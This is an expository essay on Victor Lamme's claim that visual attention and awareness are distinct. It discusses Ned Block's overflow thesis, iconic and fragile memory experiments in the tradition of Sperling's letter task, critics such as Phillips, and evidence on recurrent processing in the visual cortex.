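# Victor Lamme on attention, awareness and experience without access

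## What did Lamme mean by saying that attention and awareness are different?

Victor Lamme is a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam who works on vision and consciousness. In 2003 he argued that visual attention and visual awareness are different, and that people can have visual experiences they do not attend to and cannot report. Many psychologists and philosophers thought then, and many still think, that people see only what they attend to. The disagreement matters to the search for the brain basis of consciousness, because most experiments in that search rely on what people report, and people mostly report what they attended to.

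### The terms of the dispute

In this debate, attention means selecting some information for deeper processing than the rest. Selection is useful because the visual system receives so much information. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, carrying roughly a megabyte of raw information per second, according to Koch and Tsuchiya's *Attention and consciousness* (2007). Attention is bottom-up when something in the image draws it, such as a flicker or an odd colour, and top-down when a person directs it to suit a task. Most of the dispute is about top-down attention.

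Working memory is a stable store of about four objects, which people use to reason and to report what they see. Iconic memory is a visual trace that holds more but lasts only a moment after an image disappears. In a technique called masking, experimenters stop people from seeing a brief image by showing another image right after it.

In the 1990s the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience, such as seeing the redness of a sunset or feeling the itch of a wool sweater. Access consciousness is the availability of mental content for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. Lamme makes the same distinction but calls the two kinds phenomenal awareness and access awareness.

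A content can be accessible without anyone accessing it. Someone reading in the kitchen could attend to the hum of the refrigerator at any moment, but she makes no use of it until she does. Lamme's claim is mainly about cases like this. In blindsight, by contrast, patients with damage to the primary visual cortex can guess correctly about things in a part of the visual field where they insist they see nothing, but they cannot bring those things into view by attending to them.

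The main rival to Lamme's theory is global workspace theory, which holds that information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to the systems for memory, planning and speech. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues set out a version in 2006 in which a strong stimulus that a person does not attend to remains "preconscious", meaning that the brain could broadcast it but has not done so.

### Why awareness looked like attention

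Two sets of experiments made it natural to equate what a person is aware of with what they attend to, and *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) drew on both. In a change blindness experiment, people look at a picture of a natural scene in which a large object repeatedly shifts, changes colour, or vanishes and returns. Ordinarily the change produces a local flicker that draws attention to the spot. The experimenters mask this flicker by making the whole picture flicker at the moment of the change, by timing the change to a blink or an eye movement, or by scattering a few blotches over the scene. Observers then have great difficulty finding the change, although it is obvious to anyone who knows where to look. Eye tracking showed that people could be looking straight at the change when it happened and still miss it.

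In inattentional blindness, people miss an object, rather than a change, because their attention is elsewhere. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock had people judge which arm of a cross was longer and, after several trials, showed an unexpected shape near the cross. People often did not notice it. In a flight simulator, two of eight experienced airline pilots were so busy with guidance symbols on the windscreen that they landed through a large jet standing on the runway, both times it appeared. They could not believe the video when they saw it afterwards.

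O'Regan, a psychologist, and Noë, a philosopher, concluded that people see only what they are currently attending to. On their theory, seeing is a skilled way of exploring the world. A perceiver knows how the visual input will change as her eyes and body move, and she becomes aware of a feature when she uses that skill in thought, planning or speech. A driver deep in conversation steers by the car ahead without noticing that it is red; if she turns her attention to its colour, she becomes aware of it. O'Regan and Noë argued that, by definition, the visual field cannot look like anything to someone who attends to nothing in it. But they allowed that a person may attend to something very general, such as overall brightness or "colourfulness".

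The journal published replies alongside the article, including Lamme and Landman's *Attention sheds no light on the origin of phenomenal experience* (2001). Lamme and Landman argued that visual skill alone cannot be enough for awareness, because neurons still carry out visual inference when an animal is under anaesthesia, ignores the stimulus or reports not seeing it. O'Regan and Noë also required availability for thought and control, but this seemed to them to be an account of attention and working memory that left out phenomenal experience.

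The second complaint was about the experiments. Change blindness largely disappears if a cue directs attention to the right item after the first picture disappears but before the altered one appears. People must therefore have retained much of the first picture until the second overwrote it. Lamme and Landman inferred that change blindness measures what survives in working memory. They pointed out that people always report an experience from memory, and they saw no scientific reason to count working memory, but not iconic memory, as evidence of awareness.

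That is a fair criticism of the step from "did not notice the change" to "did not see the object". But it doesn't show that people did see the object, since a brain can hold information without any accompanying experience. In their response, O'Regan and Noë maintained that a perceiver sees an item only if she is using her visual skill to guide thought and action.

### Awareness first, attention second

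In *Why visual attention and awareness are different* (2003), Lamme argued that it is a mistake to equate awareness with the focus of attention. He gave two sets of arguments, one psychological and theoretical, the other neurobiological. He used both to define attention and awareness separately, and the definitions were also meant to explain why the two seem so closely related.

The psychological side of Lamme's distinction is mainly about whether attention selects before or after awareness. Far more reaches the eye than anyone can report, so selection has to happen somewhere in between. In one model, attention selects before awareness, so what it selects becomes conscious and reportable and the rest stays unconscious. Lamme places selection after awareness. In the central sentence of his paper, which Phillips (2011) quotes in *Attention and Iconic Memory*, he calls attentional selection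 "inherently independent of either awareness or memory". On his account, it determines whether a content moves from phenomenal to access awareness, or from iconic to working memory.

Suppose a woman glances for half a second at a ring of eight objects, each a different colour, and can afterwards name four of the colours. On the first model, she attended to four objects, became conscious of them, and then held them in working memory. Her brain processed the other four to some depth, but she had no experience of their colours. On Lamme's model, she experienced all eight colours, in a rich trace that the next image would erase. Attention moved four of them into working memory, where she could name them, and she lost the rest.

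The two models predict the same score. They differ in how they treat her likely comment that she saw all the colours but caught only a few. Lamme can accept the comment as it stands, while a defender of the first model has to explain it, perhaps by saying that she had a general impression of a full, colourful ring and assumed the detail. An arrow pointing to one object just after the ring has gone would not settle the matter. If she can then name the object's colour, information about it outlasted the ring, but she may have experienced the colour all along, or the arrow may have made her conscious of it for the first time. Phillips, who rejects Lamme's conclusion, accepts that such information persists and denies only that anyone has shown it to be conscious.

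The ordering also explains a surprising remark in the 2003 abstract, that the mechanisms of awareness overlap more with those of memory than with those of attention. Phenomenal awareness pairs with iconic memory, and access awareness with working memory. Attention is instead the step from the first pair to the second. This would explain why attention and awareness seem inseparable in daily life, because people can describe, even to themselves, only the experiences that attention has already brought into working memory.

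A year later, in *Separate neural definitions of visual consciousness and visual attention* (2004), Lamme defined attention as "a convolution of sensori-motor processing with memory". In mathematics, a convolution combines two functions so that one reshapes the other. Roughly, then, attention occurs when memory reshapes the processing that leads from stimulus to response, so that some stimuli get further than others. This definition does not refer to experience. Lamme defined consciousness separately, in terms of recurrent processing, the exchange of signals within and between brain areas. Attention affects how far this exchange spreads into areas for control and memory, and so whether a person can report an experience, but not whether she has it. Lamme called seeing without attention "non-cognitive".

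Lamme applied the idea to inattentional blindness in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006). Experimenters ask the subject whether she saw the unexpected object after it has gone, so a "no" shows that she does not remember it. Unless consciousness and memory are the same thing, she may have been conscious of the object and forgotten it. Lamme contrasted such cases with blindsight, where no manipulation restores normal sight to the blind field. People can still access information they are ignoring, and something important, such as the sound of their own name, can draw their attention. He therefore left open whether people experience the unexpected object in inattentional blindness, and thought that evidence from the brain would have to help decide.

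This is less ordinary than the word "forgetting" suggests. A person who forgets a name could once have said it, but the pilots who landed through the jet never acted as if they saw it on the runway. To count their case as forgetting, Lamme needs an experience that was never in a position to guide action, and critics doubt that such experiences exist.

### Does each occur without the other?

Separate definitions show that attention and awareness are different concepts, but experiments are needed to find out whether one ever occurs without the other in a living person. Koch and Tsuchiya sorted visual processes by whether they need top-down attention and whether they give rise to consciousness, and believed they could find processes for all four combinations. The table gives some of their examples.

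| | May occur without consciousness | Gives rise to consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| **No top-down attention needed** | Formation of afterimages; very rapid vision | Gist of a scene; items that pop out of a display; iconic memory |
| **Top-down attention needed** | Priming; adaptation | Working memory; noticing unexpected and unfamiliar things; full report |

The lower left box is the best supported. In *Attended but unseen*, Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood (2008) showed four people an arrow that directed their attention above or below the centre of the screen. A red disc and a green disc then appeared, one in each place, and 40 milliseconds later a coloured ring masked each one. Both rings were the same colour, which people had to name quickly. They answered faster when the arrow had pointed to the disc that matched the rings' colour than when it had pointed to the other disc, so attention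 was changing the effect of the discs. Yet nobody saw any discs, and the subjects were astonished when the experimenters replayed the sequence ten times slower. They might have seen the discs and forgotten them, which is the same objection Lamme raises about inattentional blindness, so Kentridge and colleagues ran a second experiment. People watched pairs of sequences, one with discs and one without, and after each pair had to say which had contained the discs. They did no better than chance over 1,400 trials each.

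Attention, then, is not sufficient for awareness, and the two cannot be the same process. Lamme also needs cases of awareness without attention, and the evidence for these is weaker. Much of it comes from dual-task experiments, in which a hard task at the centre of the screen occupies attention while an image flashes at the edge. People can still tell whether the image contains an animal, or whether a face is male or female. They cannot tell a disc that is red on the left and green on the right from its mirror image, or a rotated L from a rotated T. Koch and Tsuchiya report that people are often confident of the judgments they can make and see the image, though indistinctly. But they claim only a "near absence" of attention, because the experiments require training and concentration, and a little attention may reach the edge of the screen.

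They also report that attention can weaken an afterimage, while conscious perception strengthens it. A person who stares at a coloured patch and then looks away sees an afterimage of it. The afterimage is weaker and shorter if she attends to the patch, but it is also weaker if the experimenters prevent her from consciously seeing the patch. This is hard to reconcile with any view on which attention and consciousness are one process. One might still depend on the other, because a process can require a second process and still have different effects.

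In *The attentional requirements of consciousness*, Cohen, Cavanagh and colleagues (2012) concluded that attention is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Tsuchiya, Block and Koch (2012) rejected that conclusion in *Top-down attention and consciousness*, and each side can cite later experiments in its support.

*Iconic memory requires attention* (2012) challenges Lamme's claim that iconic memory comes before attention. Observers did a visual search while the display they had to remember was on the screen. When the search was easy, they remembered the display well. When it was hard, their memory fell almost to chance, although they searched as accurately as they did with no second task. Lamme could reply that attention helps form the memory trace and later selects from it, and that his claim is about the selection. But he would be conceding a lot, because his model links iconic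 memory to phenomenal awareness, which would then need attention too.

*We See More Than We Can Report* (2014) favours Lamme's view. People reported letters from a cued part of a display and also estimated how varied the colours were in the rest. Estimating the colours did not make them worse at reporting the letters, which suggests that they registered colour diversity without focal attention or using up working memory. But diversity is a summary of many colours, and a person could judge it without experiencing each one. Diversity is also very close to the "colourfulness" that O'Regan and Noë were willing to count as something a person attends to.

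A more recent review, Clarke's *Constructing Experience* (2024), concludes that the weight of evidence suggests conscious perception requires attention. Clarke also reports that after many trials in which a grid of letters, a coloured circle or a face had appeared in an unattended place, people often reported seeing it there when the experimenters had left it out, because they expected it. Clarke takes this to mean that illusory experiences like these may need no attention, even though perceiving real things does. The finding also weakens the evidence from people's sense of having seen more than they attended to, since the observer who says she saw the whole ring of colours may be reporting what she expected to be there. Clarke still describes the debate as largely unresolved, and *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) counts the distinction between phenomenal and access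 consciousness among the longest-running disputes in the field.

Some of the disagreement comes from how people use the word "attention". Marchetti (2012), in *Against the view that consciousness and attention are fully dissociable*, argues that researchers who report consciousness without attention have ruled out one form of attention and overlooked others. Both camps accept that top-down attention to a place or a feature can act on things people do not see. They disagree about whether people need this kind of attention to see the gist of a scene, a face at the edge of vision or a single object on an empty screen. They also disagree about whether some attention remains thinly spread over the whole scene during even the hardest dual task.

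Two other kinds of attention are difficult to test. Van Boxtel, Tsuchiya and Koch (2010), in *Consciousness and attention*, found no evidence that attention to a whole object, as opposed to its place or features, can make an unseen image prime a response, and they thought this kind might be very hard to separate from consciousness. Bottom-up attention is difficult to test because an experimenter almost always has to change the image to vary it, and this may change what people see. Lamme's own claim is about the selection that carries a content into working memory. A critic could accept this claim and still hold that some broader, thinner attention has to come before awareness.

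## Do people see more than they can report?

Lamme's model requires a visual store that holds more than working memory does and from which attention can select. The classic evidence for such a store dates from 1960, when the psychologist George Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. When he asked them to name all the letters, they managed about four, but they insisted that they had seen more than they could remember.

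Sperling then asked for one row at a time. Just after the letters disappeared, a high, medium or low tone signalled whether to name the top, middle or bottom row. People could name about three of the four letters in the cued row. They did not know beforehand which row that would be, so they must still have held about three letters from every row, or about nine in all, when the tone sounded. Phillips, in *Perception and Iconic Memory*, puts the averages at 4.3 letters without a tone and 3.04 in each cued row. The advantage shrank as the tone came later and was gone at a delay of about 300 milliseconds.

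The figure of nine letters comes from adding up rows that people named on different trials, and no one named nine letters on a single trial. It measures how much information outlasted the display. Most of the dispute is about a further question, whether people also experienced nine particular letters.

### How much people retain, and for how long

In 2003 Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme used a version of the change blindness task and found a longer-lasting store. People saw a display of rectangles, then a blank screen, then a second display in which one rectangle might have changed. As in earlier work on change blindness, a cue during the blank screen helped them a lot. They could also judge whether a rectangle had changed in either size or orientation, which suggests they retained both features.

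In *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008) showed ten trained people 4, 8, 16 or 32 rectangles, each horizontal or vertical, for a quarter of a second. After a blank interval a second set appeared, and they had to say whether the one rectangle marked by a cue had changed orientation. The cue came 10 milliseconds or one second after the first set disappeared, or 100 milliseconds after the second set appeared. With the latest cue, people could use only what they still remembered from the first set after the second appeared, which is the usual measure of working memory.

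To turn the scores into a number of objects, the experimenters used a formula that corrects for guessing:

K = N × (hit rate + correct rejection rate − 1)

Here K is the estimated number of objects in memory and N is the number on the screen. The hit rate is the share of changes a person detects. The correct rejection rate is the share of unchanged trials on which she says nothing changed. If she remembers K of the N objects, she knows the answer on K/N of the trials and guesses on the rest. Guessing "changed" more often raises her hit rate and lowers her correct rejection rate by the same amount, so the bias cancels out and the two rates add up to 1 + K/N. Rearranging this gives the formula.

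Suppose she sees eight objects and is right 70% of the time on both kinds of trial. Then K = 8 × (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) = 3.2 objects. If she is right 90% of the time, K = 8 × (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 6.4 objects. The formula assumes that she remembers each object perfectly or not at all. A faint impression of all eight could also make her right 70% of the time, and the estimate would still be 3.2.

The experiments separated three kinds of memory. The table gives typical results for simple rectangles.

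| | Iconic memory | Fragile memory | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time of the cue** | 10 milliseconds after the display | 1 second or more after the display | After a new display has appeared |
| **Capacity** | About 30 of 32 objects | 7 of 8 objects at 1 second, 5 of 8 at 4 seconds | About 4 objects |
| **What erases it** | A flash of light | New objects in the same places | Neither of these |

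Performance with the earliest cue partly reflects an afterimage in the eye. White rectangles on a black background strongly stimulate the rods, cells in the retina that keep responding for a while after the light has gone. Red rectangles on an equally bright grey do not, and Block reports in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011) that people retained only about 20 of 32 objects with these displays. A flash of light just before the cue removed the difference. But iconic memory may involve more than the afterimage. Phillips notes that displays in such experiments are usually too dim to leave one, and *A neuronal basis of iconic memory in macaque primary visual cortex* locates a basis for iconic memory in the monkey brain.

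When the cue came a second after the display, neither the colours nor the flash made any difference. Sligte and colleagues concluded that this memory, which they called fragile visual short-term memory, depends on continuing activity in the visual parts of the brain. It is fragile in that new rectangles in the same places reduced performance to the level of working memory, even though people knew these were irrelevant and tried to ignore them.

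People might have remembered a few large patterns instead of many separate objects, so the experimenters turned all the other rectangles between the two displays to make sure the overall pattern always changed. This made the task harder when the cue came late, but in a further experiment it accounted for only about 20% of the advantage. For letters, digits and signs of the zodiac, which are hard to combine into patterns, fragile memory also had about twice the capacity of working memory. Other laboratories have found smaller advantages. Block cites experiments by Makovski and Jiang in which an early cue improved capacity by 30% for colours and 40% for odd shapes, compared with at least 80% in the Amsterdam work.

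It is less clear that fragile memory is a separate store. Many researchers think the early cue simply strengthens an item in working memory before a new image can interfere with it, as Botta, Martín-Arévalo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Does spatial attention modulate sensory memory?*. In reply, Block cites an experiment in which a magnetic pulse to the right prefrontal cortex, an area important for working memory, impaired working memory but not fragile memory. On either view, people retain more of a display than the standard test of working memory reveals.

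Lamme and his co-authors described iconic and fragile memory as a possible "window on" perception without immediate access. On this reading, a memory that lasts four seconds is evidence about what a person saw at the start, even if her visual experience did not last all four seconds. They also said that researchers still had to establish that the stored representations were perceptual rather than unconscious.

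### Block's overflow thesis

Block goes further and claims that phenomenal consciousness has a larger capacity than cognitive access, which is his overflow thesis. He thinks people in Sperling's experiment experience all or almost all of the twelve letters but can access only three or four. In his view, they may experience the letters in fragments, but well enough to tell one from another.

A person could still have accessed any one of the letters, but not all of them. Block compares the letters to tickets in a lottery. Not every ticket can win, but it does not follow that any particular ticket cannot win. Evidence for overflow is therefore not yet evidence for experiences that nobody could ever report.

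Block relies on memory because it would be unsurprising if the eye took in more than working memory can hold. Once the display has gone, any information about it that people can still use must be stored in the brain, and Block thinks it is stored in areas that are good candidates for the basis of conscious vision. He cites a brain-imaging study that found traces of fragile memory in V4, an intermediate visual area, but not in the earlier areas V1, V2 and V3.

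Block had built a more general argument on such findings in 2007, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*. Because people cannot report an experience to which they have no access, he proposed to judge theories by how well they make the results of the two fields fit together, or "mesh". Psychologists find a large visual store and a small working memory, and neuroscientists find that the two depend on partly different machinery. If the neural basis of experience includes the machinery of the large store but not that of access, this difference explains why people experience more than they can access. Block takes this explanation as a reason, other things being equal, to believe that assumption about the neural basis of experience.

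The conclusion is about what experience consists of. Block allows that access might still be a causal condition of experience, just as bananas need air and light to grow, though neither is an ingredient of a banana.

The mesh argument is weaker than it first appears, because a critic can explain the same findings. If the large store is unconscious and only what reaches working memory is conscious, the difference in machinery still explains the difference in capacity. Block's version also explains overflow, but the critic denies that overflow occurs. The argument therefore depends on a prior reason to think people experience what is in the large store, and Block's main reason is that they say they do. Lamme shares Block's conclusion but has criticised this way of reaching it.

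### Was the detail conscious before the cue?

Critics have several explanations for why people might wrongly think they experienced every letter. One is the refrigerator-light illusion. The light is on whenever someone opens a refrigerator, so she might suppose that it is always on. Similarly, a person finds detailed experience wherever she directs her attention, so she may suppose that the detail was conscious before she attended to it. Block replies that there is no direct evidence for this illusion, and that even experimenters who know the results still say they see all the letters. But the experimenters can check their experience only by attending to it, so they would be subject to the illusion too. Overflow remains possible, but this objection makes such testimony much less useful as evidence for it.

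Sid Kouider and colleagues tried to produce an illusion of richness by adding rotated or flipped letters to a display like Sperling's. People sometimes mistook these for normal letters in rows that the tone did not pick out. Kouider concluded that people are only partially aware of such rows, and that they experience scattered fragments while their expectations supply the rest.

Block replies that the experiment nearly destroyed the memory it was meant to study. Kouider and colleagues reduced the contrast of the letters and masked them, and people could then name only about 1.5 letters in a cued row instead of the usual three or more. The illusion also produced an error rate of only 10 to 15%. Block accepts that the experience may be fragmentary, as long as the fragments are specific enough to tell letters apart. This seems a good reply to the experiment, but the critics' argument does not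 depend on experience being fragmentary.

Many of them hold instead that people experience the unreported letters generically, as letters but not as any letter in particular. Schlicht (2012), in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, applies the idea to Block's example of someone deep in conversation who suddenly realises that a pneumatic drill has been running outside for some time. Block says she was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along. Schlicht suggests she was at first conscious only of some indistinct noise, and that attention then made her experience more specific. This view explains why people shown Sperling's display truthfully say they saw a full grid of letters.

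Block finds it hard to understand what generic experience would be like. In the Amsterdam displays, people would have to see rectangles that were clearly longer than wide but pointed in no particular direction. Phillips (2016), in *No watershed for overflow*, answers with an argument Block made in 1983, that a picture can leave many features of its subject unspecified. Phillips also mentions that readers are aware of something like text away from where they are looking, but often fail to notice when strings of Xs replace the words there. Generic experience is therefore at least possible, but it is much harder to establish whether people have it in the half-second after a display.

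Phillips's own objection to the argument from Sperling concerns adding up the rows. Getting from three letters per row to nine experienced letters requires assuming that a person would have experienced the top row just as clearly if the tone had told her to name the bottom row. The tone could affect that experience even though it sounds after the letters have gone, because later events can change how people experience earlier ones, as masking shows. In an experiment by Weisstein and Wong, a picture of a vase and two faces interfered most with people's perception of a tilted line when the picture appeared 300 milliseconds after the line, or about 600 milliseconds after if they saw the relevant part of the picture as background. Sounds can also affect vision, for instance by changing whether two moving dots seem to bounce off each other.

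The tone might work in the same way. A high tone would lead a person to experience the top row as specific letters and the other rows generically, and a low tone would do the same for the bottom row. She would never experience more than three or four specific letters at once, though her brain had briefly held information about nine. Sperling's slogan was that "more is seen than can be remembered". Phillips prefers "more is stored than can be retrieved", which he credits to the psychologist Max Coltheart.

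Phillips accepts that this does not plausibly explain the Amsterdam experiments, because a cue that arrives a second or more later is too late to shape the original experience. He objects instead that people only had to say whether a rectangle had changed, and unconscious information can improve guesses between two answers, as it does in blindsight. In another study, people recognised kaleidoscope patterns more accurately when a second task had distracted them during learning, and were then right over 80% of the time. People can also feel that something has changed without recalling what was there before.

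Against this, Block cites a later Amsterdam experiment with coloured drawings. After detecting a change, people had to pick out the original drawing from among four. When they were given a cue during the blank interval, they could detect the change and identify the original for about four objects, compared with slightly more than one in working memory. Block admits that unconscious information could in principle guide this choice too, but he thinks that explanation is less plausible.

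He also doubts that unconscious memory is strong enough. In the one direct test he cites, people who said they had seen nothing could still compare a grating's tilt with that of a second one up to five seconds later, but they were right only slightly more than 55% of the time. Phillips points out that this grating appeared for about 17 milliseconds before a mask covered it. The Amsterdam displays lasted at least 250 milliseconds, and everyone saw that there were objects in them, so it would be surprising if both left equally weak traces.

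The Amsterdam group then looked for signs of consciousness in the stored information itself. Vandenbroucke and colleagues used Kanizsa figures, in which discs with missing wedges create the illusion of a solid shape between them. People detected changes more easily in displays with these illusory shapes, and the benefit was greater for fragile memory than for working memory. The experimenters argued that the illusion depends on conscious perception, so the contents of fragile memory must be conscious. But Phillips cites other studies in which the brain seems to complete such shapes from elements that people do not consciously see. If so, fragile memory could contain organised shapes that people do not experience.

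### Does the large store need attention?

Lamme's version of overflow also requires the large store to form before attention selects from it. Vandenbroucke, Sligte and Lamme tested this by drawing attention away from the display. They either made its timing unpredictable or gave people a second demanding task. This impaired working memory considerably but fragile memory only slightly.

Other results are less favourable. In *Iconic memory requires attention*, a hard visual search nearly abolished people's memory of a display. In *The Sensory Components of High-Capacity Iconic Memory and Visual Working Memory*, people watched for target letters during the second between a display and its cue. This disrupted their memory for colour, form and motion, which suggests they were relying on working memory by then, though the test had only four participants. Botta and colleagues told 30 people in advance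 which of six places was most likely to matter, and found that attention affected iconic, fragile and working memory alike.

Simione, Di Pace and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Attention Modulates Phenomenal Consciousness*, suggest that the answer depends on when the cue appears. Their displays contained four blue and four green rectangles, and people knew that the cue would usually point to one colour. When the cue came 600 milliseconds after the display, they were right 82% of the time for the likelier colour and 73% for the other. When it came at 17 or 200 milliseconds, accuracy did not differ reliably between the colours. Simione and colleagues infer that phenomenal consciousness has an early stage that attention does not affect and a later one that it does. But accuracy with the earliest cue was above 90% for both colours, which left little room for attention to improve it, and with only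 19 participants a small effect would have been easy to miss.

These experiments mostly show that attention improves the large store, so the store could still exist in a poorer form without attention. If the store needed attention, that would count against Lamme's model. Block's thesis could still be true, because thinly spread attention might support a rich experience while working memory held only four objects.

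### Confidence and imagery

Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, tested how well people can judge their own memory. They reasoned that if people are as conscious of what is in iconic memory as in working memory, they should be equally good at telling when their answers are right. They showed 101 people a ring of coloured letters for 250 milliseconds. Either 250 milliseconds or eight seconds later, people had to say where a particular letter had been and how confident they were. No cue pointed to a place, so they could not concentrate on one part of the ring. The experimenters adjusted the number of letters so that people were right about half the time at both delays.

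People could handle more letters at the short delay, which fits the older findings. But their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better at the long delay. Comay and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that conscious perception is rich. They also tested whether people overrate the detail in iconic memory, a common explanation of why vision seems richer than it is. In their main analysis, they found the opposite, since people were less confident at the short delay.

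The result is a problem for the view that the contents of iconic memory are conscious in just the same way as those of working memory. It is less of a problem for Block and Lamme, because judging one's own accuracy is itself a form of access, and they expect access to iconic memory to be poor. The delays may also contribute to the result. After eight seconds a person has probably either kept the letter or lost it, and can tell which, whereas a fading impression of the whole ring gives her less to base a judgment on.

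Monzel and colleagues (2026), in *Influences of mental imagery at different stages*, compared 46 people who have little or no mental imagery with 46 others on a version of Sperling's task. People with more vivid imagery tended to have better iconic memory. Block would expect some such link between iconic memory and experience. But people with vivid imagery may simply be better at forming an image from unconscious information once they know which letters to report.

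## Why does Lamme think local feedback in the visual brain is enough for experience?

Block's mesh argument needs an independent reason to think that the large visual store is conscious, and Lamme looked for one in the brain. In *Sue Ned Block!*, a commentary on Block's paper, Lamme (2008) argued that Block should also have considered fully unconscious processing and arguments from neuroscience. If researchers know how the brain processes images that people certainly see and images that they certainly do not, they can ask whether it processes unreported images more like the first kind or the second.

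### Two kinds of processing

Visual signals travel from the eyes to V1, the primary visual cortex at the back of the brain, and then through a hierarchy of visual areas to regions for thought and action. This first pass is called the feedforward sweep. In *A new low*, a defence of Lamme's theory, the philosopher Kozuch estimates that the sweep reaches the top of the visual hierarchy about 100 milliseconds after an image appears, and the prefrontal cortex after about 150. Cells already respond selectively to edges, colours and even faces during this sweep.

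Recurrent processing starts in each area soon after the sweep arrives, when cells begin to respond to signals from higher areas and neighbouring cells as well as from lower areas. In people, signals take about 60 milliseconds to reach V1 and another 15 to reach the next area, V2, so feedback to V1 cannot start before about 75 milliseconds. Michel and Doerig write in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness* that most estimates put recurrent processing in the visual areas at 100 to 150 milliseconds.

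Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema studied this change in single V1 cells of awake monkeys, in experiments described in *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*. The monkeys saw a square patch of lines tilted one way on a background of lines tilted the other way. The cells responded to the tilt of the lines after about 40 milliseconds and to the edges of the square after about 80. After about 120, they responded differently to the square and the background. A V1 cell receives direct input from only a tiny part of the image, and that part cannot show whether a line belongs to a figure. When experimenters removed the higher visual areas, the cells still responded to tilt and edges but no longer distinguished figure from background. That distinction therefore seems to depend on feedback.

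In *How neuroscience will change our view on consciousness* (2010), Lamme divided processing into four stages, based on whether it is recurrent and how far it spreads.

| | Feedforward only | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow: mostly within visual areas** | Stage 1: a masked image that a person ignores | Stage 3: an unmasked image that a person ignores, as in inattentional blindness |
| **Deep: as far as areas for control and report** | Stage 2: a masked image that a person attends to, which may affect her response | Stage 4: an unmasked image that a person attends to and can report |

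On this scheme, masking prevents recurrent processing, and inattention prevents signals from spreading.

Almost everyone agrees that people do not see images at Stage 1 and do see them at Stage 4. These stages differ in both depth and recurrence, so Lamme uses Stage 2 to separate the two. At Stage 2, masked images can reach frontal areas and affect the control of action, yet people do not see them, so depth is not enough. Lamme concludes that recurrence makes the difference, and therefore that people also experience images at Stage 3.

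The evidence about Stage 2 is less decisive than this suggests. In a brain-imaging study by Dehaene and colleagues (2001), which Kozuch discusses, masked words produced only 5% of the frontal and parietal activity that visible words did. A global workspace theorist can say that the brain never broadcast such a weak signal. But activity also fell to 19% in visual areas beyond V1 and to 9% in the fusiform cortex, a higher visual area, so the result also fits Lamme's theory.

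Lamme also argues from what recurrent processing does. When a person looks at a tangerine, to use Kozuch's example, different groups of cells detect its colour and shape, but she sees a single round, orange object. Lamme thinks that the feedforward sweep can detect these features but that binding them into an object requires recurrent processing. We consciously see organised objects, so the process that organises them is a good candidate for the basis of conscious vision. Defenders of the theory make the same argument about perceptual learning, such as learning to recognise what an ambiguous picture shows.

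In *Two neural correlates of consciousness*, Block (2005) gives a reason to expect recurrence without access. Representations compete to enter the global workspace, and the winner excludes the others. In the attentional blink, for example, people often miss the second of two targets in a rapid stream of images. When the targets were 260 milliseconds apart, people almost always rated the second as either fully visible or completely invisible, although the scale allowed intermediate ratings. Block suggests that a representation that loses this competition may still take part in recurrent loops in the visual areas and so be experienced.

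### Evidence from brain recordings

In 1998 Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse compared V1 activity in awake and anaesthetised monkeys. Under anaesthesia, cells still responded selectively to the orientation and direction of lines, but they no longer responded differently to figure and background. The signal that seems to depend on feedback disappeared along with consciousness, as Lamme's theory predicts. But anaesthetics also disrupt many other processes, including communication with frontal areas, so the result is also consistent with global workspace theory.

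The drug and brain area may also matter. The 1998 experiment used isoflurane, which causes unconsciousness. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* reports weak figure-ground signals, starting at 79 milliseconds, in monkeys given fentanyl, which relieved their pain without making them unconscious. This fits Lamme's account, but the recordings came from V4, a higher area than V1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of consciousness.

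Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme (2001) tested whether the figure-ground signal matches what an animal reports. Monkeys earned a reward for looking at a figure when one appeared and for keeping their eyes still on "catch trials", when none did. When the figure was easy to see and catch trials were rare, V1 cells responded more strongly to the figure almost only when the monkey looked at it. The experimenters then either made the figure fainter, by cutting its line segments from 16 pixels to 4, or raised the share of catch trials from 20% to 50%. In both cases the extra response was on average the same whether or not the monkey looked at the figure. With the faint figure and no catch trials, the extra response again matched the monkey's behaviour.

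More catch trials make a monkey more reluctant to respond, so Block concludes, it seems correctly, that the signal comes before the decision to report and can occur without it. He also thinks the signal may reflect the experience of seeing the figure, but it could equally be unconscious information that the monkey uses to decide. Lamme needs evidence that experience can occur without a report, and the recordings show this only for a visual signal.

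Researchers have used magnetic pulses to try to interrupt recurrence directly. A pulse to V5, an area that processes motion, makes people see a brief moving flash. Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001) found that people mostly stopped seeing this movement if a second pulse disrupted V1 between 5 and 45 milliseconds later. This delay matches the time a signal needs to travel back from V5 to V1. In another experiment, a pulse to early visual areas 100 to 140 milliseconds after a mask stopped the mask from hiding the image shown before it, perhaps by interrupting recurrent processing of the mask. Kozuch counts these experiments among the best evidence for the theory. But he notes that some researchers explain masking by inhibition between neighbouring cells, and think some of the pulses may come early enough to disrupt the feedforward sweep.

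Stage 3 is harder to study because people do not report what they see. Scholte and colleagues (2006) had people concentrate on a stream of letters while textured figures appeared in the background. People who failed to notice the figures still showed brain activity associated with separating figure from background. This suggests that recurrent processing continues during inattentional blindness, as Lamme's scheme predicts.

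Other researchers use a brain wave called visual awareness negativity, which they find by subtracting the electrical response to unseen images from the response to seen ones. The difference is a negative wave at the back of the head that usually starts between 100 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears. Its timing and location fit recurrent processing in the visual areas. Koivisto and colleagues found that the early part of the wave does not depend on whether people are looking for the kind of object shown, which supports Lamme's separation of awareness from attention. But it appeared only for images in the place people were attending to, so it does depend on spatial attention. If the wave is a sign of experience, spatial attention may come before experience.

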